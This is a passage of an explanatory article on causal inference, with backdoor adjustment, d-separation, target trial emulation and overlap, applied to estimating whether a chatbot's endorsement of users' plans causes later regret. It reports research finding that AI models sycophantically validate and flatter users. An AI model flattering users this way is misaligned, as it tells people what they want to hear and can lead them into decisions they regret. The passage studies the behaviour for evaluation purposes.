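# Estimating an AI system's real-world effects from observational data: backdoor adjustment and conditional-independence tests

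## Confounding, causal graphs and conditional independence

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies what would happen to one thing if somebody changed another. *Causal Models* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the field to the biologist Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s. Economists, epidemiologists and computer scientists have since added to it. A randomised experiment addresses such a question directly by choosing at random who gets the change, so the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. Observational data record what happened without random assignment. People who evaluate an AI system after its release mostly have observational data, in the form of logs and surveys.

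Suppose people consult a chatbot about their plans, such as leaving a job or lending money to a friend. In some conversations the chatbot endorses the plan (the treatment, X), and some users regret their decision within 30 days (the outcome, Y). Some users are already committed to the plan when they arrive (Z). They describe it in a way that invites agreement, so the chatbot endorses their plans more often. They have also stopped looking for flaws, so they regret their decisions more often, whatever the chatbot replies. Regret would therefore be more common among users who received endorsement even if endorsement had no effect on regret. Z is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome, and the misleading association it produces is called confounding.

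The usual remedy is to compare committed users only with other committed users, and uncommitted users only with other uncommitted users. To know which variables to hold fixed in this way, an analyst normally needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The evaluator of a chatbot isn't given this graph, but can test which variables in the data are independent of each other, and these independences give partial information about the graph. How far can such tests replace the graph, and what must the evaluator still assume?

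The case is invented, but its parts are plausible. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Where a conversation risked distorting a user's view of reality, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and users most often sought the validation themselves and built on it. Some users sent messages that the AI had drafted and later regretted it. Worrying conversations seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers did not attribute the increase to any particular model, partly because the mix of people submitting feedback may also have changed.

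For the two arrows out of Z there is experimental material. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 participants which way they were leaning on a series of decisions, then assigned them at random to chat with an AI or not. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. The leaning also predicted the final choice among people who had no chat, significantly so in 29 of 30 tasks. Someone with only the chat logs would see supportive arguments and matching choices going together, and could easily conclude that the chatbot pushes people further the way they already lean. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted just that. The randomised comparison came out the other way: chatting drew the two camps' choices closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. (A more sycophantic version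 of the AI drew them together less, so the flattery did have some effect. The information in the chats seems to have outweighed it.)

Frequent endorsement does not guarantee an effect either. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, and that sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair a conflict. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) objected that the human baseline came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people habitually argue. In their own matched comparison, 87% of AI advisors affirmed the user's action, against 47% of human advisors. Yet average donations from a £97 lottery prize did not differ significantly between people who talked to an AI, to a human or to nobody. The amount participants had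 intended to give very strongly predicted the amount they gave. Making a small donation is very different from sending a resignation letter, but when prior intentions influence an action much more than advice does, it is hard to estimate the effect of the advice from logs.

### Seeing and setting

The notation separates two quantities that ordinary language doesn't distinguish. P(Y | X) is the probability of regret among users whose plans the chatbot endorsed. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of regret if someone intervened to make the chatbot endorse the plan, whoever the user was. Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator in 1995, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) sets out the hierarchy that he and others later built around it: seeing, doing, and imagining what would have happened to the same people if things had gone differently.

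An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the probability of an outcome after an observed action can differ greatly from its probability when the action is set by intervention. On 20% of days Cheryl has a potassium deficiency that she cannot feel. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days each probability is 0.1. Bananas have no effect on her migraines. But 69% of her banana days are deficiency days, so P(migraine | banana) is about 0.65, while P(migraine | no banana) is about 0.12. If she instead makes herself eat a banana regardless of her state, the probability of a deficiency is still 0.2, so P(migraine | do(banana)) is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. P(migraine | do(no banana)) is also 0.26. Endorsement corresponds to the banana in this example, and commitment corresponds to the deficiency.

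The right quantity depends on the decision. Spirtes (2010), in *Introduction to Causal Inference*, contrasts an insurer with an epidemiologist, who both want to know whether moderate drinkers of red wine have fewer heart attacks. The insurer only has to predict, so the conditional probability is enough, even if wealth explains the whole pattern. The epidemiologist is considering paying people to drink wine, and so needs the probability under intervention, P(Y | do(X)). Similarly, a company can use P(Y | X) to forecast next month's complaints, but it needs P(Y | do(X)) to decide whether to retrain its chatbot to endorse less.

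One study can produce both sorts of finding. In a four-week trial of chatbot use by Fang and colleagues, which *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises, the assigned conditions had no significant effect, while heavier voluntary use was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence. Because the researchers did not assign hours of use, the trial does not establish whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people use chatbots more.

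Collecting more logs is not enough to determine a causal effect. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) explains that enough observation reveals the joint distribution of the variables, but P(Y | do(X)) depends on the causal model that generated the distribution, which the distribution alone does not contain. Sometimes the distribution and a causal graph together determine the effect, which is then called identified. Identification concerns what one could compute with unlimited data and stated assumptions. Estimation comes afterwards, and concerns how well one can compute it from the 40,000 conversations one has. A larger sample usually improves a bad estimate, but it cannot make an unidentified effect identified. The analyst may not notice the problem, because the confidence interval still narrows, but around the wrong number. Spirtes adds that even a correct causal model generally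 cannot be validated on further observational data, because its predictions concern a population that somebody has intervened on, and that population may not exist.

Many statisticians and economists frame the same questions in terms of potential outcomes. Each user has two potential outcomes, regret with endorsement and regret without it, and the data contain at most one of them. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) sets out the formal relationship between this framework and the graphical one, and an analyst can use both together.

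### Chains, forks and colliders

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second by a route that doesn't pass through other variables in the graph. Missing arrows matter more, because leaving one out means assuming there is no such direct effect. Drawing a graph without double-headed arrows also means assuming that it includes every common cause of any two of its variables. These graphs contain no loops, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable.

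The rest of this section builds on three arrangements of three variables. The first is a chain, X → A → Y. Suppose endorsement (X) makes users more likely to go ahead with the plan (A), and going ahead leads some of them to regret it (Y). Endorsement and regret are then associated. But if this chain were the only connection between them, then among users who went ahead, those who had received endorsement would be just as likely to regret it as those who hadn't. X and Y would be conditionally independent given A, written P(Y | X, A) = P(Y | A).

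The confounder makes a fork, X ← Z → Y. Endorsement and regret are associated across all users, but if Z is their only connection, the association disappears when we look at committed and uncommitted users separately. The chain produces the same pattern, so we can't tell the two apart from the data alone. Controlling for the middle variable removes a spurious association in the fork but hides a real effect in the chain.

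A collider, where two arrows meet, behaves the opposite way. Suppose users return to the chatbot (R) either because they enjoyed its endorsement (X) or because they regret the decision (Y) and want to talk about it, so the graph is X → R ← Y. Suppose also that half the users receive endorsement, half independently regret their decision, and a user returns whenever at least one of these has happened. Among returning users, half of those who received endorsement regret the decision, compared with all of those who did not, because only regret could have brought them back. An analyst who studied only returning users would conclude that endorsement halves regret, but this apparent effect would come entirely from the choice of sample.

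This can easily happen with chat logs. Sharma and colleagues note that a user who regrets following the AI's guidance may never return to the conversation to say so, which is one reason they treat their counts of realised harm as a lower bound. Missing users make a count too low, but they can create a spurious association in either direction when endorsed and unendorsed users are compared. Controlling for every variable in the database is therefore a bad idea, because some of those variables will be like R.

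### Reading independences off a graph

Real graphs have many paths between treatment and outcome, and a variable can be a collider on one path and the middle of a fork on another. The rule that handles them all is d-separation. Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang (2012), in *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*, define it path by path. Fix a set of variables to control for. A path between two other variables is open if both of these hold:

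- no non-collider on the path is in the set;
- every collider on the path is in the set, or has an effect further downstream that is.

If the set leaves no path open between two variables, it d-separates them.

In the full graph for the chatbot case, commitment affects endorsement, going ahead and regret (Z → X, Z → A, Z → Y). Endorsement affects regret only through going ahead (X → A → Y), and both endorsement and regret bring users back (X → R ← Y). Controlling for A alone closes the chain X → A → Y but leaves X ← Z → Y open. It also opens X → A ← Z → Y, on which A is a collider. Controlling for both A and Z closes every path, so the graph implies that endorsement and regret are independent given A and Z. Controlling for R as well makes them dependent again.

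The same picture gives do(X) a precise meaning. Setting X deletes the arrows into X and leaves the others alone. In the smaller graph with only Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y, the joint distribution is the product

P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z),

and after somebody sets X to x, what remains is P(z) × P(y | x, z). The factor that dropped out describes how the chatbot treats committed and uncommitted users, which is precisely the factor responsible for the confounding. If the logs contain Z, an analyst can estimate both remaining factors, and the backdoor criterion is a general test for when a set of observed variables will do this job.

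### The two assumptions that link graph and data

Inferring independences from a causal graph requires the causal Markov condition, which we have so far assumed without stating. As Ramsey and colleagues formulate it, every variable is independent of its non-effects, given its direct causes. Equivalently, if a set of variables d-separates two variables in the graph, those two variables are independent in the data given that set.

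The condition is plausible, and every randomised trial relies on a special case of it. If a coin flip determines who gets a drug and recovery is still correlated with taking it, we infer that the drug works because we assume that causally unconnected things are not correlated. But the condition can fail in ordinary ways, for example when a common cause is missing from the data or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is recorded too coarsely. Commitment surely comes in degrees. If the log has only a yes/no flag for it, the most committed users with a "yes" will still receive more endorsement and regret more, so controlling for the flag removes only part of the confounding.

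The Markov condition never implies that two variables are dependent. Concluding that they are dependent requires the converse assumption, faithfulness, under which the only independences in the data are those that d-separation in the graph requires. An analyst who trusts a graph and reads independences off it needs only the Markov condition, as *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) notes about its own results. An analyst who replaces a known graph with tests must also assume faithfulness, because they are drawing conclusions about the graph from independences in the data.

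Faithfulness fails when influences cancel. Suppose endorsement lowers regret because users feel supported, while committed users receive more endorsement and also regret more. If the two influences balance exactly, endorsement and regret are independent in the logs even though endorsement has a real effect. They become dependent once the analyst controls for prior commitment (Z). This pattern normally indicates a collider, so an analyst relying on faithfulness would conclude that endorsement and regret both cause prior commitment. The analyst can detect the mistake only by knowing that commitment came first.

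Exact cancellation is fairly unlikely. The notebook *Graphical Causal Models* compares such a balance to "an elaborate conspiracy among the conditional distributions", which almost any change in one of them would destroy. For linear models, a theorem shows that the coefficients that produce exact cancellation form a set of measure zero. Near-cancellation is much more common, and a finite sample may not distinguish it from exact cancellation. Some violations of faithfulness can be detected. If endorsement changes who goes ahead, and going ahead changes who regrets, yet endorsement and regret are independent both with and without controlling for going ahead, then no acyclic graph is faithful to the pattern, and a cautious method can flag it.

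### Graphs that no independence test can tell apart

Grant both assumptions, and unlimited data. Tests still cannot always recover the graph. The smallest example has two variables. If X causes Y, the two are dependent. If Y causes X, they are dependent. Neither graph implies any independence, and any joint distribution factors both ways:

P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y).

But the graphs imply different results when somebody sets X. Under X → Y, P(Y | do(X)) equals P(Y | X). Under Y → X, setting X does not affect Y, so P(Y | do(X)) equals P(Y). Different graphs that imply the same conditional independences are called Markov equivalent. This matters to an evaluator because equivalent graphs fit the data equally well but can give different answers to the causal question.

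With three variables, the chain X → A → Y, the reversed chain and the fork X ← A → Y are all equivalent, but the collider X → A ← Y is not equivalent to any of them. In general, two acyclic graphs are Markov equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two causes are not linked, a result that *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) credits to Frydenberg and to Verma and Pearl. Direction therefore affects independences mainly through colliders. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) also treats the harder case in which the data contain only some of the variables. Spirtes argues that a method that searches for the best-fitting graph should report every member of the equivalence class, because an arbitrary choice among them does not harm prediction but can give badly wrong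 answers about an intervention.

Stronger assumptions about the form of the relationships can sometimes distinguish between graphs in the same equivalence class. If the variables are continuous, the relationships are linear, the noise terms are independent with at most one normally distributed, and there are no hidden common causes, the distribution determines the whole graph. With discrete variables and no assumption about form, the distribution determines only the equivalence class. This limit applies to endorsement and regret, which are recorded as yes or no.

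In the basic chatbot case, commitment affects endorsement and regret, and endorsement affects regret. Every pair of variables is linked, so the graph implies no independence, and by the rule it is equivalent to the five other acyclic ways of pointing the three arrows. Commitment precedes the conversation and the conversation precedes the regret, so timing leaves only one ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem by Pearl that a known time order makes the graph recoverable without full faithfulness, if every combination of values has positive probability and no common cause is missing.

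That last condition is the hardest to check. Suppose distressed users both receive more endorsement and regret more, but the logs don't record distress. Adding this hidden confounder to the graph changes the effect of endorsement that an analyst should report. But the graph already implied no independences among Z, X and Y, and adding the confounder doesn't change that, so no test on those three variables can detect it. To make any progress, the evaluator needs at least one more variable, and the graph must be missing some arrow to or from it.

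## Stating which effect of the AI system is to be estimated

Before searching for such a variable, the evaluator must define X and Y. The question "Does the chatbot's flattery harm people?" doesn't specify which replies count as flattery, what the user would have read instead, or how long to wait for the harm. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in medicine, where investigators ask a vague question about an association, run a sophisticated model and get a precise result, such as a hazard ratio of 0.73, that is often of little use for making decisions.

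Their remedy is to write the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer the question, whether or not anyone could run it. This imaginary experiment is the target trial. To emulate it, the analyst picks out of the logs the people who would have qualified, sorts them by what they received, follows them for the period in the protocol, and adjusts for the differences that random assignment would have removed. For the chatbot, the protocol might look like this:

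| Part of the specification | Chatbot case |
|---|---|
| Unit | One user with one plan |
| Population | Adults who describe a plan they have not yet carried out, and who have not consulted the chatbot about any plan in the previous 90 days |
| Treatment | The first reply endorses the plan |
| Alternative | The first reply sets out points for and against, and recommends nothing |
| Outcome | In a survey, the user reports regretting their decision about the plan |
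| Start of follow-up | The moment the first reply appears |
| Length | 30 days |

The evaluator wants the difference between two probabilities in this population, P(regret | do(endorsement)) − P(regret | do(neutral reply)).

The alternative needs to be defined as carefully as the treatment. "No endorsement" would group neutral replies with replies that call the plan foolish, and the estimate would depend on how many of each the model happened to produce that month. Tjandra, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea*, class this as a failure of consistency, the assumption that everyone who gets a treatment gets the same version of it. Their example is a drug given in different doses, where an analyst who mistakes the dose for a confounder and adjusts for it can hide the drug's effect. Adjusting for how warmly the chatbot praised the plan could hide the effect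 of endorsement in the same way.

The outcome also needs defining for users who are still undecided on day 30, since they have no decision to regret. Hernán and colleagues call an event that rules out the outcome a competing event, and they recommend accounting for it when defining the effect instead of adjusting for it. One option is to count undecided users as not regretting. The effect then includes any change in regret that results from endorsement making people decide sooner, which seems right if the company cares about how much regret it causes.

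### Four treatments that audits confuse

Auditors might conclude that "the chatbot increases regret". The treatment they mean could be access to the chatbot, heavy use of it, endorsement from it, or the new version instead of the old one. Evidence about one of these may be of little use for estimating the effects of the others. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, access to an AI narrowed the gap between the two camps while sycophancy counteracted this, so a headline about "the effect of AI" could have reported an effect in either direction, depending on which treatment it referred to.

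When an employer decides whether to offer the chatbot to its staff, the treatment is access. The effect of the offer is an average over all staff, including those who never open the chatbot. If half the staff use it and their regret rises by 4 percentage points, while the offer has no effect on the rest, the offer raises regret by 2 points on average. Hernán and colleagues argue that such a figure correctly measures the effect of the offer, although people often call it biased towards zero.

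The amount of use is harder to study because users choose it, as they did in the trial by Fang and colleagues. Even if researchers assigned an hour a day, some participants would ignore the instruction. The per-protocol effect is the difference we would see if everybody had followed the instructions. Analysts often estimate it by comparing only the participants who did, but this reintroduces confounding because those participants differ from the rest. The protocol also has to define what counts as following it, including whether someone who stops because the chatbot upset them has broken it.

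In our example, X is exposure to one behaviour of the chatbot. The people studied are already talking to the chatbot, so even a perfect estimate of X's effect would not show whether they would be better off without a chatbot.

A new model version changes many behaviours at once, often for all users on the same day. Logs from before and after the switch also differ in season, in the news, and in who was using the product. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial remedy called shadow logging, in which the company runs both versions on the same live messages but shows users only the current version's reply. This is a good way to find out how often the new version would have endorsed the same plans, but it provides no evidence of how users would have reacted, because they never saw the new version's replies. Users' reactions may also change over time,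 because some get better at prompting, while others leave after a bad early experience and stay away even when the model has improved.

### Isolating one behaviour in a reply

A reply that endorses a plan usually has other features as well. Suppose 80% of endorsing replies end with a list of next steps, but only 30% of neutral replies do. Ignoring commitment for now, suppose also that the probability of regret is 10%, plus 5 points if the reply endorses the plan and 10 points if it includes a list. Regret then follows 23% of endorsing replies (10 + 5 + 8) and 13% of neutral ones (10 + 3), and the lists account for half of that 10-point difference.

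Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, separate the two quantities. The natural effect of a feature (10 points here) includes whatever usually accompanies it. The isolated effect (5 points) holds the distribution of everything else in the text the same on both sides. With e for endorsement, r for the rest of the reply and P* for a chosen distribution of r, it is

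E[Y(e = 1, r) − Y(e = 0, r)], averaged over r drawn from P*.

Which effect the company needs to estimate depends on what it plans to change. If retraining removes the endorsements but leaves the lists alone, the company should expect regret to fall by 5 points among the affected users. If the lists also become rarer, the fall could approach 10 points.

To estimate the isolated effect, the analyst needs a description of r, which cannot be complete. A short checklist of features will omit things that matter. A rich numerical encoding of the text omits less, but it may also almost determine whether the reply endorses the plan, leaving hardly any comparable replies that don't endorse it. Lin and colleagues call this the tradeoff between fidelity and overlap.

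In *Causal Representation Learning with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2025) face the same difficulty with biographies of political candidates. They want to estimate the effect of a military background on voters' ratings, but biographies that mention one also differ in education, family and length. They have an open-source language model generate or reproduce each biography, and record the model's internal representation of it, a long list of numbers that determines the text. Adjusting for the whole representation would fail, because it also determines whether the biography mentions military service. So they train a neural network to extract a smaller summary of the information that predicts ratings beyond the mention of military service itself. In simulations, this gave less biased estimates than earlier methods.

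Their method depends on separability, meaning that the feature can be changed while the other relevant features stay the same. For example, a sentence about the army can be added to a biography or removed from it without changing the rest. Endorsement may not be separable, depending on how it is defined. If a reply counts as endorsing when it raises no objections, then nobody can vary endorsement while holding the number of objections fixed, so the effect of endorsement apart from objections has no meaning.

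Chat logs pose two further problems. First, Imai and Nakamura assign texts to readers at random, and Lin and colleagues likewise assume that all the confounding lies within the text. In the logs, however, the user's own message prompts the reply, so the evaluator has to account for differences between users as well as between replies. Second, language models generate each word of a reply based on the words before it. If a reply opens with "Great idea", the list of next steps may be there because of that opening. If so, holding the list fixed removes part of the endorsement's effect.

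### What happened before the reply, and what happened after

In a trial, a participant qualifies, receives a treatment and enters follow-up at practically the same moment. An emulation has to reproduce this. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026) makes it the central principle that eligibility, assignment and the start of follow-up (time zero) must refer to the same occasion. Logs don't come with these moments aligned, and analysts who choose them afterwards can produce an apparent effect where none exists.

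For example, an evaluator might classify users as endorsed if the chatbot endorsed their plan at any point in the 30 days. Someone who resigned on day 2, regretted it on day 3 and never came back had much less time to receive an endorsement than someone still hesitating on day 25. Early regret is therefore overrepresented in the unendorsed group, which makes endorsement look protective. Epidemiologists call this immortal time, because a patient must survive until the treatment to count as treated. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which this error produced a hazard ratio of 0.56, apparently a large benefit. With time zero set correctly, the ratio was 1.12, which was compatible with the trial. Defining the treatment by the chatbot's first reply avoids the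 problem.

The 90-day rule in the specification deals with another bias, which comes from studying people who already use the treatment. An observational study of women already taking hormone therapy suggested that it reduced coronary heart disease, but a later randomised trial found that it increased the risk. The observational study was less likely to include women whom the therapy had harmed early on. When researchers reanalysed the same data, comparing women who were just starting therapy with women who were not, they found an increase similar to the trial's. Long-standing chatbot users are a similarly selected group, since people harmed early on are less likely to still be users. The evaluator can still include more than one conversation per person. *From Cumulative Weights to Marginal Density Ratios* (2026) sets out a sequence of emulated trials in which the same person can enter again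 whenever they meet the criteria.

Analysing only the users who answered the survey on day 30 can bias the comparison, even if the original replies were random, because answering happens after the treatment. The bias arises if endorsement affects who answers and something like distress affects both answering and regret. Hansford and colleagues give the example of a knee-replacement study that included only patients who supplied data at 12 months. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) reports that 70% of a sample of 200 observational drug studies had at least one bias that came from the design.

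Tjandra and colleagues advise controlling only for variables measured before the treatment. Endorsement may shorten a session by ending the conversation before the user has thought of any difficulties, in which case controlling for session length would hide part of the effect. A thumbs-up depends on both the reply and the user's commitment, so it is a collider and shouldn't be controlled for either. A chat database with one row per session may list the session's starting time beside its final length, which is known only after the session ends, so the evaluator should compute the length up to the reply. Similarly, a user's current profile may include what they wrote after regretting the decision, so the evaluator needs the profile as it stood at time zero.

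Personalisation complicates the timing further. A user who regrets a decision in March may tell the chatbot, which stores the fact and endorses less in April. Endorsement (X) and regret (Y) therefore affect each other, and dating each variable avoids a loop in the causal graph, as in X₁ → Y₁ → X₂ → Y₂. March regret (Y₁) is a consequence of the March reply and a possible confounder for the April reply. An evaluator can control for it when estimating the effect of the April reply, but can't treat it as an ordinary control variable when estimating the effect of months of constant endorsement, because part of that effect passes through it.

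### When there is nobody to compare

Adjustment compares endorsed and unendorsed users who were alike beforehand, so there must be some of each. This is overlap. For every value z of the control variables that occurs in the population,

0 < P(X = 1 | Z = z) < 1.

Now let the chatbot endorse the plan of every committed user, and of half the uncommitted ones:

| | Users | Regret after endorsement | Regret after a neutral reply |
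|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 400 | 160 of 400 | nobody received one |
| Uncommitted | 600 | 60 of 300 | 45 of 300 |

If commitment is the only confounder, endorsement raises regret among uncommitted users from 15% to 20%. Committed users regretted their decision 40% of the time after endorsement, but none of them received a neutral reply for comparison. Their regret after a neutral reply could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the average effect across all 1,000 users could be as low as 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (40 − 100) = −21 percentage points or as high as 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (40 − 0) = +19. More conversations under the same rule would not narrow that range. A regression will often produce a single figure anyway, under the assumption that endorsement affects committed and uncommitted users equally.

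This is a particular problem for a company considering fewer endorsements, because it wants to know the effect on users who receive them now, and 400 of those 700 users are committed. The evaluator can get a sound answer by restricting the population to uncommitted users, but this answers a different question, so the evaluator should change the specification to match.

AI systems can break overlap more thoroughly than doctors do. If a chatbot always picks the most probable next word, its reply is in principle a fixed function of the messages, the stored profile and the company's hidden instructions. Controlling for all of these would make P(X = 1 | Z) equal to 0 or 1 for everybody. Controlling only for commitment restores overlap, because equally committed users word their messages differently, but the wording then determines who receives endorsement, and the evaluator has to argue that it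 has no other connection with regret. The problem is smaller if the system picks words partly at random, since identical conversations can then lead to different replies, and smaller still if the company logged the probabilities.

To check overlap, Tjandra and colleagues suggest fitting a model that predicts the treatment from the variables that influence it. Very accurate predictions suggest that overlap is poor. Inaccurate predictions are only weak evidence that overlap is good, since the model may just be a bad one. They also recommend asking whoever assigns the treatment. For a chatbot, that means the engineers, who will know whether a filter prevents it from ever endorsing certain plans.

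### When one user's treatment affects another

So far we have assumed that each user's regret depends only on the reply that user received. Interference violates this assumption, and it matters most in markets. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, half of them with a cover letter written by an AI. Applicants with the AI letter get 70 of the jobs (14% of them succeed) and the others get 30 (6%). The comparison suggests that the letters raise the chance of getting a job by 8 points. But if everyone had an AI letter, there would still be only 100 jobs, and the success rate would be 10%, the same as if nobody had one. Assigning the letters at random would not solve this problem, because the letters mostly moved jobs from one applicant to another.

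With interference, a person's potential outcome depends on everyone's treatments, Yᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ), so "the effect of the treatment" is undefined until the evaluator specifies what the others receive. The usual solution is to compare larger units, such as towns or labour markets, chosen so that most of the influence stays within each unit, but this leaves far fewer units to compare. In the regret example, interference is probably mild, though two colleagues may consult the chatbot about leaving the same team. Retraining is a less obvious source of interference. If the company trains next month's model on this month's ratings, one user's reaction changes the replies that strangers receive.

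### What an outside auditor can obtain

A company's own evaluator may have all the columns that the specification requires, but outsiders usually don't. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sorts auditors by access. Internal teams can inspect the model and its training data, trusted third parties and regulators get partial or sometimes full access, and external researchers can typically only send inputs and look at the outputs. An auditor who can only send inputs can still learn a good deal about when the chatbot endorses plans, for example by sending the same plan a thousand times in committed and uncommitted wording to measure the arrow from Z to X. But such a test yields no data on Y, because no real user is making a decision.

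The European Union's Digital Services Act may eventually make more data available. Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data from very large platforms and search engines. One covers publicly accessible data, which would not normally include private conversations. The other, under Article 40(4), lets vetted researchers request non-public data. According to the European Commission (2025), vetted researchers must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or the measures against them, and publish their results free of charge.

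The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is uncertain whether these duties cover the conversations that matter here. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that the duties apply to the search function, while most people use the chat, which need not search the web. They think there is a case for treating the chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

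The vetted route has been slow. It opened in October 2025, and by 20 May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests but none had obtained data, according to Brandstätter's (2026) *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. By September, AlgorithmWatch was already using its vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. The national regulator has 80 working days to check an application and draft the request to the company, which can then ask for amendments or mediation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver*.

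The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* points out that researchers also have to name the data they want without knowing what the company holds. Companies must publish catalogues, but these need not be exhaustive, and Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* finds it unclear whether the right of access covers inferred data. This is a serious gap for our evaluator, because a company's score for how committed a user sounds would be inferred data and might be the best available measure of the confounder.

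With a written specification, the auditor at least knows to request messages up to the first reply, the model version, the stored profile at that moment, and any record of random assignment. The company will rarely have records of regret. The auditor could instead recruit users who agree to share their conversations and answer a survey 30 days later. These volunteers may be less embarrassed by their decisions than other users, so the auditor would have to narrow the population in the specification to match.

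## Adjusting for confounders when the causal graph is known

An evaluator who has a specification, the logs and a correct causal graph can use the graph to determine which variables to control for before looking at the data. The evaluator then needs the data only to estimate probabilities.

### The backdoor criterion

A backdoor path is a path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment, such as X ← Z → Y. Any association along such a path is not an effect of the treatment. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gave two conditions under which controlling for a set of variables Z removes all of this association and leaves the effect intact:

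- no variable in Z is an effect of X, direct or indirect;
- Z blocks every backdoor path between X and Y, meaning that every such path is closed once we control for Z.

This is the backdoor criterion. If Z satisfies it, the effect is identified, and

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The derivation is short. First divide the population by the value of Z, which the rules of probability always allow:

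P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)).

Setting X can change only variables that X affects, and the first condition excludes these from Z, so P(z | do(x)) = P(z). Among users with the same z, the two conditions leave only causal paths open between X and Y. The distribution of Y is then the same whether we observe X = x or set it, so P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | x, z). Substituting both results gives the formula.

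The adjusted sum differs from the ordinary conditional probability, P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x), only in its weights. It weights each group by its share of the whole population rather than by its share among users who received treatment x.

Z can consist of variables that aren't confounders, as long as they block the backdoor paths. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) gives an example in which the season influences both whether a sprinkler is on and whether it rains, and the sprinkler and the rain both make the pavement wet. If nobody recorded the season, controlling for rain is still enough to estimate the sprinkler's effect on the pavement, even though rain doesn't influence the sprinkler, because rain blocks the only backdoor path.

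If the data allow it, an evaluator can always adjust for the direct causes of X, which Pearl showed are a valid adjustment set in any acyclic graph. For a chatbot, however, controlling for everything that directly determines the reply can eliminate overlap, so the evaluator usually needs a smaller set, or one further from the treatment.

### The chatbot case with 10,000 conversations

Let commitment (Z) be the only confounder, with these results:

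| | Conversations | Regret after endorsement | Regret after a neutral reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 4,000 | 900 of 3,000 (30%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |
| Uncommitted | 6,000 | 225 of 1,500 (15%) | 450 of 4,500 (10%) |
| All | 10,000 | 1,125 of 4,500 (25%) | 700 of 5,500 (12.7%) |

The raw gap is 12.3 percentage points. The adjusted probabilities are

P(regret | do(endorsement)) = 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 15% = 21%

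P(regret | do(neutral reply)) = 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 10% = 16%,

so endorsement raises regret by 5 points. The other 7.3 points come from the mix of users. Committed users make up 67% of those who received endorsement and only 18% of those who didn't, and they regret their decisions 15 points more often whichever reply they get.

Here the effect is 5 points in both groups, so any weights would give the same difference. Suppose instead that endorsement raised regret by 10 points among committed users and had no effect on the others. The average effect over all users would be 4 points. Among users who currently receive endorsement, it would be 6.7 points, because two thirds of them are committed. A company deciding whether to endorse less needs the 6.7-point figure, and can get it by using P(z | X = 1) as the weights instead of P(z).

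### Variables to leave out

Going ahead with the plan (A) is a mediator, a variable on a causal path from treatment to outcome, so controlling for it removes some or all of the effect from the estimate. Controlling for a consequence of going ahead, such as a request that the chatbot draft a resignation letter, removes part of the effect, because the request is strong evidence that the user went ahead.

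Controlling for a mediator can also create a false association. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) describes a well-known case from epidemiology. Infants of smokers die more often than other infants, but among infants with low birth weight the pattern reverses. A plausible explanation is that birth weight is a collider, because smoking lowers it and so do birth defects and malnutrition, which can themselves be fatal. If the mother of a low-birth-weight infant didn't smoke, one of those other causes is more likely. Similarly, users who went ahead without any endorsement may have acted out of desperation, and people who do so may regret it more.

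Restricting the controls to pretreatment variables avoids these mistakes. It doesn't follow that the evaluator should control for every pretreatment variable. Suppose cheerful users write upbeat messages, which the chatbot endorses more often, and that users in debt regret their decisions more often. Both kinds of user tend to switch on the app's daily reminders, which have no influence on endorsement or regret. The graph contains the path

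endorsement ← cheerfulness → reminders ← debt → regret,

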